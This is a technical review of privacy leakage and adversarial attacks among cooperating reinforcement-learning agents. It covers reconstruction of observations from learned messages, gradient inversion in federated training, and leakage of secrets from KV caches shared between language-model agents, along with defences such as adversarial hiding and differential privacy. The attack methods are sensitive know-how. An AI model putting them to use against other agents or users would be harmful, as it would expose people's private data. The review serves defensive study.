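# Privacy Leakage and Adversarial Attacks When Agents Share State in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning

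## What do cooperating learning agents share, and where can it be read or altered?

Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. An agent is a program that senses its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical score; "deep" means that a neural network picks the actions. Researchers study such teams for vehicle fleets, drone swarms and underwater robots, among other uses. An agent usually senses only a small part of the environment, so agents send data to one another, and engineers often pool the whole team's data for training. Anyone who receives or intercepts the data may learn private facts about the people behind the agents, and anyone who can alter it may change how the whole team behaves.

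### Cars at a junction

Traffic Junction, a test problem that researchers have used since 2016, resembles a junction where connected cars arrive from four sides, each knowing its own position, speed and destination but unable to see the others. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) uses a version with up to ten cars on a 14-by-14 grid. Each car follows one of four routes (straight on, left, right or a U-turn), and at every step it either moves one cell or stays put. Cars in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) also sense anything within one cell, in addition to their own position and velocity and the direction of their goal.

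What one car senses at one moment is its observation. The state is the complete situation, with every car's position, speed and route. The reward is the score that the team receives at each step, which in the 2025 version is

$$r_t = -\Big(c\,K_t + d \sum_{i} w_{i,t}\Big)$$

Here $K_t$ is the number of collisions at step $t$, $c$ is the penalty for each one, $w_{i,t}$ is the number of steps since car $i$ arrived, and $d$ is a penalty for delay. The sum is over the cars present. The whole team shares one score, so a car can benefit from braking to let two others through.

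A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it has sensed into an action. An action value is the total reward the team can expect if the agents take a given set of actions now and follow their policies afterwards. Researchers put these pieces together in a model with an unwieldy name, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it, for tasks without a fixed end, by eight ingredients, which can be written as

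$$\big(N, S, A_i, O_i, T, \Omega, R, \gamma\big)$$

- $N$ is the set of agents, here the cars.
- $S$ is the set of possible states.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$ (move or stay).
- $O_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive.
- $T$ gives the probability that the agents' joint action turns one state into another.
- $\Omega$ gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the last joint action and the new state.
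- $R$ gives the team's reward for a joint action in a state.
- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The team seeks policies $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, one per agent, that together maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. Here $h_i$ is the agent's history of past observations and actions, which it keeps because a single observation rarely determines the state of the environment.

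### Why agents share at all

Partial observation makes the problem far harder. According to Amato, the worst-case effort to find the best policies grows polynomially with the size of the system when agents see the full state, but roughly doubly exponentially for a Dec-POMDP. Sharing moves a team towards the fully observed case. At the junction, the cars' positions are both the most useful thing to share and the most revealing. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Communication from Policy* that the positions of all the cars together determine the state, so cars that broadcast their positions no longer have a partial view.

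Canesse and colleagues trained cars without vision to cross junctions using only messages, with a success rate of 99.3% on an easy junction and 97.2% on a medium one. They did not test a team without messages, so the results show that messages are enough for the task but not how much they add. In an older method, CommNet, each car receives an average of the others' internal signals. It succeeded only 31.2% of the time on the same easy junction with the same bandwidth, so being able to communicate is not enough by itself.

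In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wittner (2026) reviewed 29 publications and found that teams in which all agents message each other consistently beat teams without messages. One exception is Corridor, a hard combat map in the video game StarCraft II, where *MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 77% win rate for a method without messages and 73% for its own method, which uses them.

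Zuo and colleagues also measured how much communication a team needs. They estimated how far the team's expected reward would drop without each message, then trained the agents to stop sending the messages that made little difference. On a hard version of the junction, the agents kept about 5% of their communication and still matched the best success rate. Most of the cars' broadcasts therefore disclosed information that the task didn't require. However, the pruning ranks messages by their value to the team, not by how much they disclose, so the remaining 5% may well be the messages that reveal where a car is.

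### What agents share, and when

While acting, agents exchange messages. In the notation of Canesse and colleagues, agent $i$ computes a message from its history and then acts on its history plus the messages of its teammates:

$$m_i = \mu_i(h_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i\big(\cdot \mid h_i, \{m_j\}_{j \neq i}\big)$$

The function $\mu_i$ writes the message. It may copy the raw observation, but more often it is a neural network that outputs a vector. Nobody chose what the numbers in this vector mean, and training shaped them only to be useful to the receivers. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022) found in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* that most methods send an encoding of what the agent observed or intends to do. The vector looks like noise to a person, but it is computed from private observations, and a receiver may be able to recover them from it. Agents can also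 send advice, such as a recommended action, and an agent that asks for advice normally has to describe its situation first.

Zhu and colleagues describe systems where agents communicate through a central proxy instead of directly with teammates. The proxy is a program that gathers every agent's local observations and sends back guidance. At a road junction, the proxy would be a roadside computer with a complete live record of the traffic.

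Agents share more during training. The most common arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the team's data are pooled while the agents learn, and each agent then acts on its own inputs. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the finished policy needs only the local observation, $a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$. The critic, a second network that scores actions during training, takes the full state and every agent's actions, $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, and is not used after training. Amato compares this arrangement with two alternatives. Under central control throughout, each action depends on every agent's data, and the number of joint actions and observations grows very quickly with team size. Agents that learn separately throughout don't have to share anything, but each must learn while the others' behaviour keeps changing. Many teams that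 use centralised training with decentralised execution still send messages after training.

The pooled data are individual records rather than summaries. *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gohari, Hale and Topcu, 2023) aims to make private an algorithm in which a central node stores each agent's history, action and next history, along with the team's reward, and repeatedly samples from this store. For real cars, the store would be a trip log. Agents can instead keep their logs and send gradients, which are lists of numbers that specify how each weight in a network should change. *Trusted AI in Multiagent Systems* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that these updates cannot contain more information than the data behind them, but acknowledges that gradients may still leak private information.

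*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) lists privacy among the reasons why central training may be infeasible. Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, remove the central node. Their agents pass features to neighbours, who pass them on over several hops, during both training and execution. The method matches or beats strong centrally trained teams on standard tests. But it is designed to let every agent estimate what the whole team observes, so each agent holds an approximation of the information a central server would have held.

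### What the data give away

Gohari and colleagues note that a self-driving car's records can reveal commuting patterns and the owner's home, places of worship and nightlife. Cleaning robots that coordinate by exchanging maps share a floor plan. Home batteries that coordinate their charging share household energy use, which shows when people wake, leave and go on holiday.

One reading is mostly harmless. A car at one junction, about to turn left, discloses one choice out of four. Ten junctions in a row allow $4^{10}$, or about a million, different sequences of turns, and very few drivers share the one that leads from a particular house to a particular office. Repeat the recording for two weeks and the first position each morning gives the home address. In general, if $Z$ is the private fact and $o_1, \dots, o_T$ are the readings, the information they carry about $Z$ adds up as

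$$I(Z; o_1, \dots, o_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(Z; o_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

No term in the sum can be negative, so a longer record never reveals less. The observer must know that the readings come from the same car, but a continuous track of positions is usually enough to establish this. Some designs collect the record themselves, such as the method of Canesse and colleagues, in which each agent can keep a cache of every message that anyone has sent since the start of the run. They switched the cache off at the junction, where current positions are enough, and found that it helped in tasks where old sightings stay useful.

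Whether a disclosure is wrong depends on its context as well as its content. Gohari and colleagues use the theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type and terms of transmission. For example, a car's owner wants it to send its position to another car it might hit, but may not want the other car's manufacturer to keep that position on file.

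### Who can read or alter the data

Most of the research concerns five kinds of attacker. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives.

| Attacker | What it sees or changes | When | Do encryption and authentication stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside eavesdropper | Reads messages, gradients or records in transit | Training and execution | Yes, apart from the timing and size of messages |
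| Honest-but-curious teammate | Reads and can store every message it receives | Mostly execution; training too if agents exchange gradients or features | No |
| Curious server | Reads pooled records or gradients; as a live proxy, current observations | Mostly training | No |
| Outside tamperer | Alters messages in transit, or interferes with sensors | Mostly execution | Altered messages yes, sensors no |
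| Compromised agent | Sends false messages or takes harmful actions as a team member | Training and execution | No |

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key. Message authentication attaches a tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. If anyone changes the message on the way, the tag no longer matches and the receiver discards the message. At the junction, these tools stop an outsider with a radio from reading or rewriting positions. They don't stop a teammate from reading them, because the teammate must decrypt the message to use it. They also don't stop a hijacked car from using its genuine key to send a false position with a valid tag, because authentication verifies who sent a message and that it arrived intact, but not that its content is true.

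This protection is incomplete even against outsiders. Some agents learn to transmit only when they have something worth sending, so an encrypted message is itself a clue that something has happened. An attacker can also do damage by altering messages, even if the receiver detects and discards every altered one, because the team still loses those messages. Zuo and colleagues deleted messages at random in StarCraft battles and a simple hallway task, and the performance of several teams that relied on full communication collapsed once more than 20 to 30% were missing.

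For attacks that change behaviour, the standard classification comes from Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, a survey whose journal version appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025. It sorts attacks on finished, running agents by their point of entry, the "attack vector":

- Action perturbation changes what the agent does after its network has decided, for instance between a car's computer and its brakes.
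- Observation perturbation changes what the agent senses.
- Communication perturbation intercepts a genuine message and alters it.
- Malicious communication sends a newly written message to the target.
- Natural adversarial examples involve no interference with data at all. The attacker acts within the rules, say by driving in an odd but legal way, to create situations that the victims' policies handle badly.

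Standen and colleagues expect altered messages to be harder to defend against than newly written ones, because an altered message seems to come from a trusted source, though they did not test this. A compromised teammate could write any message it liked, and the others would still trust it. Only two of the 57 papers they analysed covered communication perturbation, and two covered malicious communication.

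### How to state the strength of an attack or a guarantee

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's network and can compute exactly how its output responds to each input. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and must work from observed behaviour or a substitute network. White-box access is more plausible when all the agents in a team run copies of one shared network, as many teams do. If a fleet of cars does this, an attacker who extracts the network from one car has it for all of them.

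The perturbation limit η caps how far the attacker may move any input value. If $x$ is the true input and $x'$ the altered one, then

$$\max_k |x'_k - x_k| \le \eta$$

With positions on the 14-cell grid scaled to run from 0 to 1, η = 0.05 lets an attacker shift a car's apparent position by up to 0.7 of a cell in each direction. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026), which includes the junction among the targets of its white-box attacks, limits the overall (Euclidean) length of the change and counts the altered messages separately, so its limits do not translate directly into η. The idea of a small limit comes from work on images, where a person might notice a large change. Robustness up to some η covers only attackers who stay within that limit, and according to the 2023 survey, attackers on the message channel probably do not need to, because nobody can read a learned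 message by eye.

On the privacy side the usual yardstick is differential privacy. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure, such as training with added noise or sending a noisy message. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

The privacy budget ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any output an observer might see, and δ allows for small violations of that limit. If δ = 0 and an observer starts at even odds on whether a certain trip is in the data, the output can raise their confidence to at most 52.5% when ε = 0.1, 73% when ε = 1, and 99.995% when ε = 10. Gohari and colleagues treat values up to 10 as acceptable. These are worst-case limits, and real attacks may achieve much less, but at ε = 10 the formula alone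 guarantees almost no privacy.

The protection depends on what counts as a record as well as on ε. If a record is one reading, the guarantee covers one reading, and for $k$ readings from the same car the bound loosens to $k\varepsilon$ (again with δ = 0). At ε = 0.1 per reading, the bound for a hundred readings is 10, so a value of ε that looks strict for a single position can leave a driver's daily route almost unprotected.

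## Can private observations be recovered from messages, and can messages be trained to hide them?

A neural network can often reconstruct an observation from a learned message if it is trained on enough observations paired with their messages. Researchers have shown this for camera features that simulated cars send each other and for the internal data that language-model agents share. There seems to be no published attack of this kind on the learned messages of multi-agent reinforcement learning teams, though several research groups have built most of one to help teammates understand each other.

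### Why a learned vector is not anonymous

A reconstruction attack has two phases, which *Diffusion-aided Task-oriented Semantic Communications with Model Inversion Attack* (2025) describes for an eavesdropper on a wireless link that carries image features. In the setup phase, the attacker collects pairs of observations $o$ and messages $m$, and trains a decoder $D$ to minimise the average squared error

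$$L(D) = \mathbb{E}\,\|D(m) - o\|^2$$

After that the attacker only listens, and runs the finished decoder on each message it picks up.

Pairs of observations and their messages are hard for an outsider to get but not for a teammate. If all the agents run copies of one network, any agent can feed observations into its own copy and read off the messages. A server that holds the team's training data already has real pairs.

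The attack's best possible accuracy depends on how many different observations produce the same message. The decoder that minimizes squared error outputs the average of the observations that fit the message, and its remaining error is their spread around that average. Suppose a car is equally likely to be in any of 14 cells along a road, and its message reveals only whether it is in the near half or the far half. The message reduces the root-mean-square error of the best guess from about 4 cells to 2.

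Mutual information measures the same leak without reference to any particular decoder:

$$I(O; M) = H(O) - H(O \mid M)$$

Here $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the observation before the message arrives, and $H(O \mid M)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the example, the uncertainty about the car's cell starts at $\log_2 14$, or about 3.8 bits, and the message removes one bit.

A useful message cannot bring this number down to zero. The receiver's action $A$ responds to the sender's observation only through the message, and processing a message cannot add information about where it came from (a result called the data-processing inequality). So, for a receiver whose own observation stays the same,

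$$I(O; A) \le I(O; M)$$

Training can hide private facts in a message to the extent that they are separate from the facts teammates act on. If the receiver brakes for half of the sender's possible positions and drives on for the other half, the message must carry at least one bit about the position. But other cars don't need to know the sender's colour or its owner's name to avoid hitting it, so the message can leave those out.

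### Teams that learn to decode each other

Some communication methods train agents to preserve information about observations or states instead of hiding it. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021), each agent compresses its camera view into 128 features, turns the features into a message, and trains a decoder to rebuild the features from the message. The training loss is the attacker's loss given above, except that it uses features instead of raw pixels. *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (2023) merges the team's broadcasts into one representation that is meant to reflect everything the team observes, and in *M2I2* (2025) agents learn to reconstruct the global state as they combine incoming messages. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) uses no decoder, but it trains messages to be similar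 when they come from similar states and different otherwise, which probably makes them easier to decode.

In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring a leak. They use a language model to write the code that decides what each agent sends. Then they train a decoder to estimate every element of the global state from an agent's own history, once with the incoming message and once with the message set to zero. An estimate counts as a success if its squared error is below a threshold. The language model uses the success rates to add messages where agents fail to recover the state, then adds more where some agents recover it less well than others. A privacy auditor could run the same comparison and look for low success rates instead of high ones.

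If an auditor fails to reconstruct an observation from a message, that is only weak evidence that the message is private. Bae and colleagues compared methods on a StarCraft II task in which a single unit, the Overseer, sees the enemy and the others have to infer its position. In one method, agents shared their full observations, but the estimates of the enemy's position were still inaccurate after two million training steps. The shared data included the position, since the Overseer could see it, but the decoder failed to find it, which Bae and colleagues attribute to redundant information.

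These decoders recover the state of a game, where nobody's privacy is at stake, but at the junction a decoder that rebuilds the state also tracks every driver. An honest-but-curious teammate would hardly need to design an attack, because the team's own training produces the decoder. Existing privacy attacks in reinforcement learning have other targets. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019), for instance, recovers facts about a single agent's training environment from its finished policy, and other attacks start from gradients. Nobody has measured how much of a driver's record an attacker could rebuild from a trained team's messages, and the best available numbers come from neighbouring fields.

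### Rebuilding camera images from shared features

*Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies shared perception among cars, without reinforcement learning or driving decisions. Each car converts its camera images into a bird's-eye-view map, a grid of its surroundings in which each cell holds a vector of learned features. It sends this grid to nearby cars, which merge it with their own to label what is in each part of the scene.

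Wang and colleagues trained a reconstruction network $R$ to turn a received grid back into the sender's front camera image $I$. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{rec}} = L_{\text{dis}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{perc}}$$

where $L_{\text{dis}}$ is the average absolute difference between pixels and $L_{\text{perc}}$ compares the content of the two images, as a standard image-recognition network represents it. The rebuilt images showed clear visual details, including the type and colour of nearby vehicles. Wang and colleagues warn that criminals could use this to follow a particular vehicle, such as a police car, without being there.

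Their defence is a small hiding network $H$ that transforms the grid before the car sends it. They train $H$ in a contest with $R$, and retrain the perception network $P$, which labels the scene, so that it can read the altered grids:

$$\min_R \; L_{\text{rec}}, \qquad \min_{H,\,P} \; L_{\text{seg}} - \lambda L_{\text{rec}}$$

The reconstruction network is trained to lower its error. The hiding network is trained to raise that error while keeping the labelling error $L_{\text{seg}}$ low, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on hiding.

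| Measure | Original features | After hiding | Change that favours privacy or performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (difference between two sets of images in overall statistics) | 281.5 | 378.1 | Up |
| PSNR (pixel accuracy, in decibels) | 13.44 | 12.89 | Down |
| SSIM (structural similarity; 1 means identical) | 0.352 | 0.347 | Down |
| Segmentation accuracy (overlap with the true labels, %) | 57.29 | 57.28 | Up |
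| Processing time (milliseconds) | 158.75 | 174.23 | Down |

The defence barely reduces accuracy and adds about 10% to processing time, but how much it improves privacy is much less clear. FID rises by a third, while PSNR and SSIM barely change. PSNR falls by 0.55 decibels, which corresponds to about 14% more squared error per pixel, or a typical pixel error of 23% of the brightness range instead of 21%. A fourth measure, which compares images at several layers of a neural network, rises only from 0.712 to 0.736. FID compares whole collections of images rather than each rebuilt image with its original, so it can rise because the rebuilt images look less like photographs, even if each one still shows the right cars in the right places.

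The sample images in the paper look much more degraded after hiding, so the defence probably removes some detail. Wang and colleagues don't report whether a person or a classifier can still identify a vehicle's type and colour, which would be a more useful test.

They also don't report training a new decoder after freezing the hiding network $H$, as a real attacker would. Every participating car needs $H$ to send its own features, so anyone who owns one of the cars can run $H$ on as many images as they like, collect the input-output pairs, and train a new decoder on them.

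A rebuilt image can also reveal where the sender is. In *Privacy-Aware Sharing of Raw Spatial Sensor Data for Cooperative Perception*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) fed 183 short streams of simulated camera images to an existing vision model, which estimated the camera's position and direction in all of them, at 0.09 seconds per frame. They point out that sensor noise and driving patterns can identify a vehicle over long periods even if it keeps changing its pseudonym. They reject neural encoders as a way to protect raw sensor data because the receiver needs a trained decoder to use the data.

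Liu and colleagues suggest that the sender instead share an image of the scene rendered from a false viewpoint. When cars claimed positions about 12 metres from their true ones, a simulated receiver matched senders to the wrong physical cars only 25% of the time. The false images still helped the receiver judge depth. Its relative error ranged from 0.0083 to 0.0127 across nine false viewpoints, compared with 0.0088 with true images and 0.0142 with no sharing.

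### The same contest between language-model agents

*LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri et al., 2026) applies adversarial hiding to teams of language models. These agents don't learn by reinforcement in a shared environment, but their messages are similar to learned vectors. When a language model reads text, it stores vectors called keys and values for each word or word fragment in a KV cache. Agents can send each other this cache instead of writing text, which in one test cut response time by about three quarters. But the cache also encodes any private information the agent has read.

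The attacker sees some or all of the transmitted caches $M$ and trains a decoder to output agent $i$'s secret $s_i$. Asif and colleagues compare the decoder's loss with the loss of a guesser who sees no messages:

$$\text{leakage} = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(s_i)] - \mathbb{E}[-\log p(s_i \mid M)]$$

This difference equals the mutual information between the secret and the messages when the decoder is perfect. A weaker decoder gives a smaller value, so the measured leakage is a lower bound on the true leakage.

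LCGuard inserts a small network that alters each cache before the agent sends it. Training alternates between the decoders, which minimise their reconstruction loss, and the altering networks, which minimise the task loss minus $\beta$ times the reconstruction loss. In the per-agent version, each agent trains against a decoder that sees one link, while in the full-system version the decoder sees all the messages at once. The figures below are for chains of four Qwen3-4B models on the PrivacyLens privacy benchmark. An attack succeeds if another language model judges that the decoder's output means the same as the secret.

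| Method | Attack success | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected caches | 87.1% | 0.780 |
| PrivAct (trains agents to keep secrets out of their outputs) | 84.5% | 0.612 |
| ADAPT (adds random noise to the caches) | 33.2% | 0.285 |
| LCGuard, per agent | 25.9% | 0.650 |
| LCGuard, full system | 21.6% | 0.710 |

Checking only what agents write can miss leaks through their caches. PrivAct scores 0.820 on the benchmark's own privacy measure, against 0.420 without protection, yet the decoder recovers secrets from the caches almost as often as before. The full-system version of LCGuard does better than the per-agent version in every reported setting, which suggests that messages reveal more together than individually. In a separate comparison, strengthening the hiding by raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 2 cut attack success from 32% to 19.5% but also lowered helpfulness from 0.730 to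 0.535.

The exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Asif and colleagues tested three decoders against the full system at $\beta = 0.25$, ranging from a small two-layer network to a four-layer transformer. Attack success rose with decoder size, from 28.5% to 32.0% to 36.5%, with no sign of levelling off, so a larger decoder might recover more. They also don't describe training a decoder from scratch against the finished guard.

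The design itself may leave much private information in the messages. The altering network adds a correction to each key and value vector, but the correction passes through a bottleneck a quarter as wide as the vector, so it can change the vector along at most a quarter of its dimensions. The rest reaches the receiver unaltered.

In the tables, all five methods have identical attack success and helpfulness for the Llama 8B model, to three decimal places, on two benchmarks with different tasks and different numbers of agents. Independent measurements would almost never agree like this, so the numbers for at least that model need checking.

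### What a fresh decoder finds

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran the test missing from both of these experiments. They trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race from the network's internal vectors, using dialect as a stand-in for race. At the end of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same data. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training. When the network was trained without an adversary, the attacker was right 64.5% of the time.

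A likely reason is that the two networks keep adapting to each other during training. When the adversary learns to decode some private information, the encoder changes how it represents that information, and the adversary has to learn the new representation. An adversary at chance level may have nothing left to decode, or it may not yet have adapted to the encoder's latest changes. Once the encoder stops changing, a new decoder has time to learn how the encoder represents the information.

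Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, gave them more weight, and trained against several at once, but this helped only a little. Five adversaries together reduced the new attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, and with ten the network failed to learn its main task. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same problem on other data, where a plain logistic regression recovered a considerable part of what adversarial training was supposed to suppress. *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019) sets out the sensible procedure, which is to freeze the encoder and keep training the adversary. There is evidence that the information is gone only if the adversary still fails.

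Adversarial hiding can still make reconstruction much harder. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, tested several defences for image classifiers that run partly on a user's device and partly on a server. Their attackers had full access to the encoder and its training data. On small photographs of everyday objects, the adversarially trained encoder PATROL raised the attacker's squared error about 21-fold, from 0.0014 to 0.0293, while accuracy fell from 91.9% to 89.6%. On faces, it raised the error about 11-fold, and accuracy fell from 86.7% to 79.2%. Xia and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell further on faces because the classifier needs the same features that identify a person. Positions at a junction are also both private and needed for the task, so I expect hiding them to reduce performance too.

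Teams can also use adversarial training to hide facts that their movements would reveal. In *An Adversarial Approach to Private Flocking in Mobile Robot Teams*, Zheng, Panerati and colleagues (2019) tuned a robot flock's controllers against a network that predicts the leader from every robot's path. They report good flocking with a lower risk of exposing the leader. The evidence again covers the observers used in training, and it concerns paths rather than messages.

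### Penalising the information itself

Training can also penalise mutual information directly, instead of trying to beat a particular decoder. If $J$ is the team's expected reward, $Z$ the private fact and $\lambda$ the weight on privacy, the objective is

$$\max \; J - \lambda\, I(M; Z)$$

The data-processing inequality means that no decoder can extract more information about $Z$ from $M$ than $I(M; Z)$, however much computing power it has. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (Cundy and Ermon, 2020) applies this argument to a single agent whose actions might reveal a sensitive part of the state. Cundy and Ermon note that withholding the sensitive variable from the agent isn't enough, because other variables may reveal it, as a postcode can indicate race. Their trained policies hid the sensitive variable in a control task and in a welfare-allocation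 problem based on census data.

*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) adds a similar term to multi-agent reinforcement learning, based on how much information an agent's actions carry about its goal. In a simple game, rewarding this information increased a partner's reward, and penalising it reduced an opponent's. This work also concerns actions, but the same term could apply to messages.

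The guarantee depends on knowing $I(M; Z)$, and nobody can compute it exactly for large networks. Cundy and Ermon train a network $q$ to predict the sensitive variable from what the observer sees. For messages, and if the overall distribution of $Z$ is known, the resulting estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\log q(z \mid m)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(z)] = I(M; Z) - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z \mid m)\,\|\,q(z \mid m)\big)\big]$$

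The last term measures how far $q$ is from the best possible predictor. It is never negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Because $q$ is again a decoder, training can lower the penalty either by reducing leakage or by moving $q$ further from the best predictor. A mutual-information penalty therefore needs the same check with a fresh decoder as adversarial hiding.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a different estimator with the same weakness. A network $T$ scores pairs of outputs and secrets, and the true value is the highest that any such network could reach:

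$$I(O; S) = \sup_T \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}[e^T] \Big\}$$

Here $O$ is an agent's output and $S$ its secret. Any particular $T$ gives a value at or below the true one.

Asif and Amiri also prove a bound for agents that work in a chain. If agent $i$'s output reveals at most $\varepsilon_i$ about its own secret (an amount of information, not a differential-privacy budget), the final output of $N$ agents reveals at most $\sum_i 2^{N-i}\varepsilon_i$ about all the secrets together. For five agents with equal limits, that is 31 times the limit for one agent. If the agents' secrets and their other inputs are all independent, applying the data-processing inequality at each step gives a tighter bound of $\sum_i \varepsilon_i$, or 5 times the limit. But agents that work on the same request usually have related inputs, in which case neither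 bound necessarily applies.

A real guarantee needs a bound from the other side, a limit on how well any decoder can do. Xia and colleagues prove one. If $x$ is an input with $d$ values and $z$ the transmitted features, the mean squared error $\xi$ of the best possible decoder satisfies

$$\xi \ge \frac{1}{2\pi e} \exp\!\left(\frac{2H(x \mid z)}{d}\right)$$

To use the bound in training, they add noise to the features and approximate their distribution with a mixture of bell curves. Adding the resulting penalty to existing defences raised their attackers' average error by 12.9% to 48.2%, with almost no change in accuracy. But the bound also requires the entropy of the original images, which they could not compute, so they used a chosen constant instead. The method can therefore rank encoders by how much they leak, but cannot guarantee that a particular encoder keeps the error above a stated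 level.

Even an exact value of $I(M; Z)$ would measure only the average leak from a single message. Cundy and Ermon treat an observer who sees the whole sequence of actions as a separate, stronger threat. The average can also be small even when a few messages leak a lot. If a home address takes 20 bits to specify and one message in a thousand discloses it completely while the rest disclose nothing, the average leak is only 0.02 bits per message. Differential privacy limits the worst-case leak, and *DPMAC* (2023) applies it to reinforcement learning teams by adding random noise to their messages.

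## Does it stop the leak to share only gradients or actions?

Sharing only what agents compute from their observations, such as gradients or actions, doesn't reliably keep the observations private. A server that receives one gradient per step from a simulated household robot can recover the robot's actions and a rough picture of what its camera saw. Finished policies can reveal where the agents trained, and an observer who knows an agent's policy can sometimes work out the agent's position from its steering alone.

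Federated learning is the usual way to train without pooling data. A server sends the current network to every agent. Each agent acts in its own environment, computes a gradient from its own data, and sends back only the gradient. The server averages the gradients, updates the network, and sends it out again. Raw data, such as trip logs and camera images, never leaves the device.

### How a gradient carries an observation

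An agent computes its gradient from its observation, and in simple cases the server can reverse the calculation. Suppose the first layer of the network turns an observation $x$ into $y = Wx + b$. For a training loss $L$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta\, x^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta, \qquad \text{where } \delta = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

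Each row of the weight gradient is the observation multiplied by a number, and the bias gradient contains that number. If a car's scaled position is (0.5, 0.2) and that number is 3 for one neuron, the car sends (1.5, 0.6) and 3, and the server divides (1.5, 0.6) by 3 to get the position back.

Networks for camera images usually start with convolutional layers, which apply the same weights all over the image, so this division doesn't work. The server can use gradient inversion instead. It starts from random noise, computes the gradient the noise would produce as an input image, and adjusts it until its gradient matches the one the agent sent. *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots* (Li, Ding and Zhao, 2023) tested this on robots in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. The attacks on two learning algorithms, DQN and REINFORCE, identified the robot's action correctly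 in all 240 samples. With DQN, the server can read the action directly from the gradient, because only the chosen action's value enters the loss, so only one entry of the last layer's bias gradient differs from zero.

The rebuilt colour images had an average PSNR of 21.0 dB for DQN and 17.1 dB for REINFORCE, which correspond to typical pixel errors of about 9% and 14% of the brightness range. When the robot had only a depth camera, the average for REINFORCE rose to 37.2 dB, an error of 1% to 2%. A depth image rebuilt this accurately reveals the size of the room. However, Li and colleagues attacked untrained networks, and each gradient came from a single observation.

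A guess that matches the gradient can still be wrong. He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when a network learns action values, the reward $r$ and the next observation $o'$ affect the gradient only through one number, the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a')$$

With γ = 0.9, a target of 1.9 could come from a reward of 1 followed by a situation worth 1, or from a reward of 0.1 followed by a situation worth 2. In the video game Seaquest, an older attack produced an image without the divers that were in the real one. He and Anle narrow the choice by penalising observations far from a known average, rewards outside the possible range, and next observations that disagree with a separate model of the environment. This requires some of the training data, and they assume the attacker has 0.3% of it. The reconstructed next observation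 probably comes more from the environment model than from the gradient.

### Reading the action from the last layer

Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*, attack a whole sequence of gradients at once. In their attack, TRACE, the server is an honest-but-curious party. It knows the network's design and weights because it sent them out, and it receives one gradient per step, in order. The agents learn with PPO or A2C, two common algorithms that train a policy together with a critic. The two differ in how they limit changes to the policy, but at the weights the server has just sent out they give the same gradient:

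$$g_t = \underbrace{-\hat{A}_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)}_{\text{policy}} + \underbrace{2c_v\big(V(o_t) - \hat{R}_t\big)\nabla V(o_t)}_{\text{value}} \; \underbrace{-\, c_e \nabla H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o_t)\big)}_{\text{entropy}}$$

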